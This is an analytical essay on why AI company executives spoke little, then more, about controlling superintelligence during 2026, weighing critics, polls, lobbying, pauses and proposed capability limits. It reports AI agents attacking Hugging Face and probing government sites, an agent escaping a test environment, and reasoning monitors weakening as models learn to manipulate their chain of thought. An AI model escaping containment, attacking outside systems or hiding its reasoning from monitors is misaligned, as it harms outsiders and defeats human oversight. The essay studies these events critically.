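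Newport argued that most agents of this kind are harmless and that millions of programmers use them every day. He cited OpenAI's review of tens of millions of records from coding agents, which found no high-severity incidents. He thought the danger came from a narrow type with four further features: the agent has hacking tools, its model has lost the guardrails that make it refuse dangerous requests, few checks limit what it may do, and it runs unsupervised for hours or days with instructions never to give up. He claimed that companies could stop building these agents with almost no loss of expected revenue.

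That last claim is doubtful. An agent that can work alone for a day is worth more to customers than one that needs checking every ten minutes, so companies have a strong commercial reason to want long, unsupervised runs. They could more easily give up the hacking tools and put back the guardrails. But finding out whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack requires letting it try, and the safety frameworks call for such tests. Even if this testing is necessary, Newport would still be right that OpenAI did it recklessly.

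In a follow-up, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he wrote that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough. He dismissed the hope that models will improve themselves as a story futurists have told since the 1960s.

Gary Marcus, who sat beside Altman at the 2023 Senate hearing, has long argued, similarly, that language models fail unpredictably outside what they have learned and that scale alone will not fix this. Newport reports that Marcus recently called for a boycott of OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer products. Neither Marcus nor Newport thinks the technology is safe just because it is weak.

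### What survives the results of late 2026

Events in 2026 have weakened the claim that superintelligence is a fairy tale. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Two days earlier, the company had said that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. One of Newport's readers objected that models had gone from failing ARC-AGI-3 to solving it in a few months. Another replied that benchmarks test contained knowledge rather than raw intelligence, but that is a weak explanation for a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for decades.

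None of this amounts to a superintelligence. In August 2026, for instance, AI models were still poor judges of safety research, so Newport's description of their abilities as jagged, in his first essay, is still fair. In his follow-up, he wrote that developers were "many, many key technical innovations away", but the need for many innovations is much weaker evidence of a long wait when models can do part of the research.

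Marcus's point about scale may well be correct, but it offers little reassurance because no company is relying on scale alone. Besides making language models larger, developers of the systems that produced the results of 2026 trained them by trial and error, gave them tools and set many copies to work together.

Newport's other main argument, that the pursuit of superintelligence does harm whether or not anyone reaches it, has held up much better. He reasoned that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about damage along the way. The Hugging Face attack, which required nothing close to superintelligence, resulted from experiments that he compared to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one would finish the course.

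### Whether it was a sales pitch

Newport thinks the companies believe what they say, but other critics doubt it. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) describes many of Altman's statements as more like "hustles" or "pitches", and says *The Gentle Singularity* presents AI as all upside. This is slightly unfair, because the post calls for solving alignment, but its 100 words on safety are easy to miss. Critics cited by Axios suspect that even the companies' warnings are advertising, meant to raise valuations and invite regulation that would protect the largest companies.

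The suspicion is reasonable, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026 and Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion. But it doesn't explain why executives said little about control earlier. If talking about danger helps to sell AI, they should have talked about losing control while they were raising money in 2024 and 2025, but they mostly talked about abundance. A critic could reply that they used fear in 2023, optimism in the next two years and fear again in 2026, depending on market conditions, but that explanation would fit anything they said.

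Coxon's account is also evidence against the claim that executives use fear to sell. He described executives who sounded sensible in public and frightened in private, which is the opposite of what a sales tactic would produce. He had little to gain by lying. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. His fears could still be wrong, and sincere people can work for a company that profits from what they say.

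### Critics who object that nobody asked

Häggström also objected that AI companies were putting people at risk without asking them, a complaint that would stand even if the companies were sincere and had a good chance of success. He imagined a taxi driver at a bridge that is starting to lift, who offers to jump the gap to save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compared the driver with Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. With AI, he argued, nobody knows the probability of disaster, the possible gains and losses are vastly greater, and Altman, unlike the driver, had not asked the people he would put at risk.

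Häggström found a precedent in the first nuclear test. In 1946, a year after the test, three physicists from the Manhattan Project reported that a nuclear explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but added that further work was highly desirable. Häggström compared this to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, but also recommended further research.

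Some people would accept a risk if the benefits were large enough. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson named the largest chance of extinction he would tolerate in exchange for advanced AI his "Faust parameter", and set it at 2 percent. Häggström warned against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every release carried an independent risk *p*, the chance of surviving *n* of them would be

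(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 2 percent, this falls below one half at the thirty-fifth release. The risks may not be independent, because successive models share training methods that either work or don't. In that case, the total risk would grow more slowly. But a company that considers only its next model will still underestimate the risk it is asking other people to bear.

It is harder to say how people would be asked for their consent. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. If everyone on Earth could veto a large engineering project, none would be built, but without a veto some people would bear risks they had not agreed to. Häggström therefore gave up on individual consent and argued for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters understand it. He wrote in August 2025 that "we have none of this".

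An obvious reply is that elected governments could stop the companies and have chosen not to. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that America could not pause because China would not. An accountable official made that decision. Häggström would say that nobody asked the voters, and he doubted that China's leaders wanted to destroy the world any more than America's did. His own remedy is also incomplete, because people in Bolivia and Norway would die in the same catastrophe but cannot vote in American elections.

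Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes the complaint more angrily, calling it a form of tyranny to build such a technology without permission. Its most damaging evidence is something Altman told the New Yorker in 2016. He said OpenAI was planning a way for wide swaths of the world to elect representatives to a governance board, because if he weren't involved he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never created the board, and Truthdig claims that he was lying. A change of plan over ten years doesn't prove that, but his remark shows that he already understood the objection in 2016.

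### What the polls asked

Critics who object to the lack of consent often cite polls, which measure several different things.

| Poll | People asked | What the poll asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, released October 2025 (Hardin) | Americans, national poll | Whether superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable | 64% said it should; 5% supported the status quo |
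| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 likely US voters | A choice between pairs of opposing statements | More than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI |
| Pew, 2026 (Truthdig) | US adults | Whether more AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | Half more concerned, 10% more excited |
| Glassdoor (Truthdig) | US employees | Whether they view AI favourably | 43% positive, 53% negative; 81% positive in 2019 |

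Only the October poll concerns superintelligence. It supports the statement's first condition fairly well, but the institute's president, Max Tegmark, overstated the result when he said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He counted everyone except the 5 percent who supported what the press release calls "the current status quo of unregulated development". That would include people with no opinion and people who want fast development with some rules. If respondents saw the word "unregulated", it would also have put some of them off.

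The February poll, which the institute published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), has a similar weakness. Sampling error on 1,004 people is only about three percentage points, but the wording could affect the results much more. When people must choose between two opposing statements, those with mixed feelings have to pick one, and few will pick a statement that makes development sound careless. Pew's question also lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, which is why its two figures add up to well under 100 percent.

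Truthdig concluded that the public would probably vote to end the whole enterprise. The polls don't show that, because someone can dislike AI at work, or feel more worried than excited about it, and still want a cure for cancer or fear that China will get ahead. The polls do support a narrower criticism that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute made when the statement came out, that developers had not been "asking humanity if this is OK". His institute had asked only Americans, though that was more than the companies had done.

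### Warning in public and lobbying against rules

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote in September 2026 that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists and trade associations "to do the very opposite". He said OpenAI, for example, had worked to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

Axios also includes a reply from OpenAI, which said it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents publicly. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that his preferred policy was "to have one", and that the lack of one was the big issue. This doesn't answer Bores, because a company can drop a voluntary safeguard when it becomes expensive, and mandatory audits exist to prevent that.

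OpenAI's better defence is that it proposed audits of the most advanced models in a policy paper that April and has consistently said it wants one national system rather than fifty state ones. A company could sincerely favour federal audits while opposing state ones. But Congress had not passed a law requiring audits, so opposing the state bills meant those states would have no mandatory audits for the time being. In September, OpenAI endorsed some state bills it had not supported before, which suggests its position was changing.

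Bores's charge also applies to executives who have started to discuss control again. They risk little by talking about danger if their lobbyists remove the rules that would follow. Support for a particular bill with real penalties is therefore better evidence that they have changed their minds than another essay would be.

### Contradictory demands and partial answers

Executives could not have satisfied all these critics by speaking more openly. Anyone who shares Mowshowitz's fears should welcome Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence, but Newport called the same exchange "deranged" and titled his essay as though Anthropic had issued a threat. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other researchers backed the extinction warning while the Pentagon rejected it. A month later, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei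 of an alarmist approach before Anthropic's share sale (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). An executive who had kept quiet about control to avoid such reactions would have felt that this was the right decision.

The critics' arguments also depend on different facts. Truthdig bases much of its case on executives' estimates of the risk of extinction, such as Amodei's 25 percent. If those numbers are marketing, as others suspect, the charge that executives are gambling with everyone's lives is much weaker. It still has some weight, because Häggström argued that even a successful superintelligence would upend work and society, and that this too needs consent.

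A reliable method of control would address Yudkowsky and Soares's concern about extinction, but it would add to the concern raised in Truthdig that whoever controlled a superintelligence could hold on to power permanently. If the public voted to go ahead, that would meet the demand for consent without making the system any safer. The Statement on Superintelligence avoids this problem by requiring both public support and scientific agreement.

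Amodei came closest to accepting the criticism that there was no plan. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," he said of Coxon, according to paddo, though he then published a plan to keep building. He also called for a slowdown, warning that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*). On 18 November the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) still singled out Anthropic, even though its leaders had conceded the most. The campaign's organisers evidently cared more about what Anthropic was building than about how frankly its leaders spoke.

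Executives have conceded less on consent. In late November, Amodei said that AI must answer to democracy and that he did not want to "surrender human free will" to it, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Suleyman agreed with him. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) adds that Amodei accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. Amodei's position addresses the fear that AI will govern people, but not Häggström's objection that nobody had asked voters whether they wanted superintelligence. A company could build a superintelligence that answers to democracy without asking them.

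## Why executives began to speak of control again in 2026

By the time Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, the executives he accused of hiding their fears had been discussing control in public for some months. In June and July they proposed that outsiders test their most advanced models. By the end of November Amodei had postponed training a model, and Altman was asking for limits on how capable superintelligence may become. An explanation of why they had said so little about control should also fit how they returned to the subject.

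### The July proposals and the staff petition

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a plan for regulating the most advanced models in the five weeks up to mid-July. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, it was the first time the three rivals had agreed in writing on the problem and roughly how to address it. All three wanted outsiders to examine models before the public could use them, and a body with the power to limit access to dangerous models.

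They disagreed about who should run that body. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release immediately, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Hassabis, who published on 14 July, proposed a body like FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers at the industry's expense and under federal oversight. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first, and the reviews might later become compulsory. Altman, writing in the Financial Times, preferred an American-led international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The forum would certify companies and countries, and use access to advanced models and markets to make them comply.

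Altman's position was again close to the one he took in 2023, when he asked the Senate for a licensing agency. But all three plans dealt mainly with the release of models. Inspectors who test finished models can keep a dangerous one from the public but can do little about one that gets out while its developer is still testing it.

That happened within a week. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face and moved to stop them. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported on 2 August.

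On 28 July employees of the leading laboratories published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development if it began to move beyond human control. Constantin gives 1,134 signatories for July, while Axios put the number above 1,200 by 2 August. Both counts are probably right, since more people could sign in between.

The signatories asked the government to develop tools to slow or stop AI development, but did not ask it to use them. The request was modest, which may be why so many people who earn their living from AI could agree on it. Not all of their employers resisted. Altman told reporters at the Capitol on 29 July that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter. He had also talked to the White House about such tools, and wanted the government to decide when to use them.

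Altman had sounded much less worried a few days earlier. In a podcast released the weekend after the breach, he said humanity was now "in the singularity", the moment when AI surpasses people, and that he expected it to be "hugely positive, awesome for the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He may have recorded the interview before he knew about the attack.

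### Which incident led to which pause

OpenAI slowed its work three times between July and September, for three different reasons, and Anthropic followed in November for a fourth.

| Company and date | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late July, two weeks | Training of its latest models | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, from early August | Work on Astra | Signs that Astra had critical cyber capabilities |
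| OpenAI, from late September | Training and running of its most capable models | An agent's escape from a test environment on 20 September |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | No incident; to improve security and alignment |

Axios dated the Hugging Face breach to August, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) and the Associated Press both date the breach and the first pause to July. The confusion may have arisen because OpenAI announced its new security measures only on 18 August.

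OpenAI slowed Astra in August over a cyber risk unrelated to the breach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* treats this finding and the breach as separate developments. On 1 September the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold, the first to do so. It released Astra with stronger safeguards two days later, less than four weeks after the slowdown was reported.

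Reports of the September pause are the most confusing because they suggest different reasons for it. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports the pause alongside OpenAI's admission, a few hours earlier, that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites, but they had done so during the summer. In a technical report that Kahn describes, OpenAI said it paused because an agent had escaped from a secure test environment onto the internet on 20 September. The technical report is better evidence because it explains the timing of the pause and what OpenAI had to repair before resuming.

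The escape did little harm, but it came a month after OpenAI announced improvements meant to prevent another one. By then the company had admitted to dozens of further incidents, some involving government websites in the United States and Australia, though until September it had reported none after 20 July. It could no longer say it had fixed the problem. Condon reports that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

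These pauses differ from the stopping conditions critics had asked for, because OpenAI decided on the July and September ones after something had gone wrong. They still delayed OpenAI in a close race, whereas no blog post had slowed it down.

### What Pachocki and Amodei admitted in September

Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, between the second and third of these slowdowns. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. OpenAI's leaders had not been so frank since 2023 about lacking a method to control superintelligence.

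Pachocki also explained what was missing by distinguishing goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to do its assigned task, from value alignment, which is whether it acts on good principles when its instructions are unclear or the situation is new. Developers train for value alignment in two main ways. They can reward behaviour that fits a written set of principles, but the model may not extend those principles to situations that training did not cover. In the Hugging Face attack, for instance, the agents respected a rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of other rules. Developers can also build on the decent behaviour that a model has absorbed from human writing, but that behaviour may give way under heavy training on hard objectives, because the model can learn to twist well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal.

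Developers therefore depend on checking a model's reasoning. OpenAI mainly does this by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The company avoids rewarding or punishing that reasoning in training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki gave three reasons why the method was getting weaker. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

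He wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He added that this did not make faster progress the right choice for everyone collectively, but he did not propose that OpenAI give up the race. These views are consistent, because a company may want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone.

OpenAI's Dean Ball went further in a personal essay quoted by Axios. He imagined "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, and wrote that a "genuine loss of control event" was entirely possible if people did not act.

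In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also saw the Hugging Face attack as a warning to every company, because a more capable swarm of agents that was no better aligned could have done catastrophic damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with an employee's access, that developers in democratic countries agree on standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to having such evaluators.

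He also defended having rejected a slowdown in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so he thought studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought even one or two extra years would be well spent.

This is a reasonable argument about when time is most useful, but it understates the value of the earlier period. OpenAI's Superalignment team found plenty to study in 2023 with models much weaker than Astra. The argument also doesn't explain why Amodei didn't give the condition in advance. If a slowdown becomes worthwhile once models are capable enough to learn from, he could have written that in 2024, and readers could then have judged whether models had reached that point.

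### Three statements in nine days

The next change came at Meta, whose leader had said least about losing control. On Sunday 22 November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Wang was responding to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude.

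Wang criticised the "lazy thinking" of people in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable. He urged laboratories to leave their default path, but he did not say what Meta would stop doing. When others reacted, he pointed to Meta's safety procedures and to Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving people. His warning is still hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's August essay, in which Zuckerberg was surprised that AI developers were so "filled with doom".

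Eight days later Amodei published a sequel to his September essay. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that he was willing to extend the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up almost half its lead.

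Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to give people time to examine a model before it helps build its successor. Amodei wanted a law to set the wait at 60 to 90 days, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

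Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day wait to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposed, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to become dangerously capable. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two Amodei had hoped for in September. The voluntary wait delays even less than it seems, because Anthropic can keep using its older models for the same research.

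Amodei also offered a condition for stopping, though a vague one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed AI could be built safely, and added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He had written nothing like this in his essays of 2024 and January 2026. But nobody outside the company can tell what evidence would change its mind. The law he proposed is firmer, since ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes him as wanting to block "the training or deployment of models" that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

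Altman and Brockman published their post on the same day. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to commit to this. This is the strongest statement on control that OpenAI's leaders have made since the company was founded in the hope of building AGI safely, and it covers building the system as well as releasing it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also called it imperative to continue building smarter AI.

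### Limits that move, and a score to measure them

*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes two principles that Altman and Brockman proposed. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

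A limit needs a measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which Pachocki had put forward a week earlier. A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to every word that might come next. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities that it gave to the words that actually came, then over *N* words

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*)

Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of one half the first time and one eighth the second. The product is one sixteenth, and the perplexity (lower is better) is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing evenly among four words each time.

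Constantin quotes OpenAI's description of perplexity as its "closest approximation of model IQ". The description makes some sense, because a model that predicts the last line of a proof has to follow the proof. Developers can also measure perplexity with little compute during pretraining, before a model has learned to act as an agent. Pachocki had written in September that better pretraining was making models smarter without written reasoning, so developers could treat a falling score as a warning that they will soon be able to see less of what a model is thinking.

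But perplexity has serious weaknesses as a legal limit. The score depends on which text the model reads and how the developer divides it into words, so companies would have to use the same test and keep it out of their training data. After pretraining, developers also use reinforcement learning, tools and large teams of agents, which can make a system far more powerful without improving its predictions. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and a score for one model would not have shown what they could do together.

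Perplexity also has no obvious score that marks human-level ability, because even weak language models guess the next word better than people do. Somebody would have to decide by other means which score counts as "too far beyond people". Perplexity could then help to show whether a company had passed that score.

Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman also left open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, and what would happen to one that didn't. They wrote that society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. In 2023 they and Sutskever had at least proposed an international inspectorate. Altman had revived a similar idea in July, and in September he asked the UN Security Council for shared standards, but he and Brockman did not connect either proposal to the new limits.

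Downes concluded that the post was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair to the draft but too harsh on the idea, because a limit can change over time and still restrict what companies do. American regulators once kept twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, then allowed 120 minutes and later 180 as engines proved more reliable. Airlines had to obey each limit while it lasted, because a regulator decided when the evidence was good enough. If AI companies judge their own safeguards, they can loosen any limit that depends on those safeguards whenever they choose.

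### Whether people should hand decisions to AI

Altman had spent much of November warning against a different way of losing control, in which people surrender decisions to advanced AI. Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future* (2026) reported this warning early in the month. On 18 November he told the New York Times that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he and Brockman agreed that giving control away would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards.

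Most discussion of superintelligence had concerned people losing control by accident. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) concerns people giving up control deliberately. It reports that some employees at Anthropic believe people will, and often should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Ball, who calls this belief the "silent consensus", told Mills that it was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome the prospect.

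The critics mainly targeted Amodei. He said in February 2026 that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI once it far surpassed them. In November 2024 he had predicted that AI systems might run research projects and direct human scientists. A product slide from several years ago, disclosed in litigation, described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". But Amodei has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that he had often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

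Those who favour handing over some decisions point to self-driving cars. If machines are statistically safer drivers than people, they argue, insisting on human drivers leads to more deaths. The same reasoning would apply to an AI that diagnosed illness or prevented disasters better than any human.

The example shows that people can delegate a decision and keep control of it for as long as they can take it back. A city that allows driverless cars can ban them next year. Taking a decision back becomes harder when the AI can draw on far more knowledge than anyone who might overrule it, or when nobody remembers how to do the work without it. An AI that allocated an economy's resources would be much harder to withdraw than a fleet of taxis. The two sides probably agree about the taxis, but it's unclear from the slide and the spokesperson's reply what Anthropic would do about an AI that allocated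 the economy's resources.

By November the dispute had also given executives a reason to talk about control that had little to do with safety research. Mills found that some were privately frustrated by talk of a handover because it fed a growing public and political backlash against AI. Promising that people will stay in charge responds to that backlash and distinguishes a company from Anthropic, which many regard as leading the field. These advantages do not make Altman insincere.

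### What had changed and what had not

At least four things changed during 2026. AI systems became much more capable and began to speed up their own development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI. The companies' models attacked outsiders, and the companies' staff organised. The US government, which had promised to leave the industry alone, intervened twice by mid-July to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

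The money at stake and the rivalry with China did not change much. On 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. The administration still refused to slow the industry as a whole. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Later that month President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI's dangers, but Condon reports that Trump thought the fears were overblown and told reporters that America would not be "putting on brakes".

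Neither the Hugging Face attack nor the later petition can have started the change, because both came after all three plans for regulation and after the June statement by Altman and Pachocki that powerful systems must stay under human control. Washington's interventions overlapped with the plans and may have prompted them, since a company facing improvised restrictions has reason to prefer predictable ones. But the two interventions that Axios describes concerned Anthropic and OpenAI, so this explanation fits less well for Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who also published a plan.

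The attack better explains why executives moved from testing finished models to slowing development. Amodei named it as one of his two reasons, and OpenAI's first pause followed directly from it. Growing capability is the only one of the four causes that was present throughout, and it prompted Wang. But capability also grew in 2024 and 2025, when executives said little about control. Several causes changed at the same time, and a single sequence of events at a handful of companies, whose leaders read one another's essays, cannot show how much each cause contributed.

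### How the explanations hold up

The weakest explanation is that executives avoided the subject by redefining superintelligence. Meta never withdrew its description of superintelligence as a personal tool, yet Wang, its chief AI officer, warned about losing control of it. Altman and Brockman used the ordinary meaning of superintelligence, defining their limits by how far AI exceeds people. Redefinition may still have helped Zuckerberg leave the problem of control out of his 2025 letter.

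The belief that developers will learn to control AI as they build it fits the reversal better than it fits the earlier silence, since Pachocki and Amodei spoke up once serious faults had appeared. Both still hold this belief. Pachocki wants automated researchers to work on alignment, and Amodei thinks today's models have finally made a slowdown useful. But the belief doesn't explain why OpenAI's leaders were frank in 2023, when there were few faults to learn from.

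When executives spoke of control again, they spoke partly about their companies' technical documents. Pachocki wanted governments or auditors to turn commitments such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy into mandatory standards, so he evidently no longer thought that voluntary frameworks were enough. If executives had simply left control to these documents, they would have had no need to raise it again themselves.

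The lack of a method for controlling superintelligence cannot by itself have kept executives quiet, because they still had none when they began to talk about control again. But it seems to have shaped what they said. In the second half of 2026 they proposed inspectors, waiting periods and limits, which would all allow more time to find a method. They said little about how anyone would supervise a system smarter than its makers once that time ran out.

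Coxon suggests that executives had feared sounding foolish, which could explain why their statements came close together. Warning about losing control takes less courage after a thousand employees and two rival chief executives have done it. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the statements would also have clustered if everyone had reacted to the same events.

Incentives explain the most if the executives' audiences changed, and some did. Staff signed a petition. Officials who had dismissed safety began to delay releases, and by late November Lotz reported that power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. Amodei said that recruits influenced companies too. He asks people who choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he has found that those companies then become much more interested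 in the practice. After Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators, Altman called it a great idea and said that OpenAI would do the same.

Investors proved less of an obstacle than executives might have feared. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to close at $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the delay, having fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before. Other news could have moved them, and a six-week delay is a much smaller commitment than a promise to stop. Still, after this it is hard to argue that a chief executive could not mention control without losing investors' support.

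The incentive explanation, like the charge that the warnings were a sales pitch, can be stretched to fit anything. It can be tested only if it predicts what kind of statements executives would make. Self-interested companies should prefer rules that bind their rivals equally, place little burden on them and leave the details for later. Altman and Brockman's proposal fits that description closely. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay fit it less well, because each company held back alone while its competitors kept working. According to a comment under StanislavKrym's post, Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

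Critics of the July plans had again raised the suspicion that safety rules would protect the companies that wrote them, since start-ups and open-source developers would struggle with a complicated certification process. Shared limits could also spare the leading companies an expensive race. Competition law normally treats competitors that agree to hold back a product as a cartel, and Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination he wanted was legally difficult without the government's support.

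Unlike a licence, a cap on capability holds back whichever company is in front and lets the others catch up, so it would probably constrain Anthropic before OpenAI. That makes OpenAI's proposal look more convenient and Amodei's call for pacing less so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, still objected to Amodei's argument that a company can best raise the industry's standards from the lead. He replied that this meant Anthropic was racing to superintelligence to set a good example, and that rivals would copy the racing too.

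A rule that suits the leading companies can still be a good one, just as arms control treaties have suited the countries that already had the weapons. The important question is whether the companies will accept inspectors they do not choose and penalties they cannot waive. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei has asked for mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license. In October, OpenAI promised in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* to publish concrete policy proposals for pacing "soon". The post of 30 November set out the principle and a unit of measurement but did not say who would inspect the companies.
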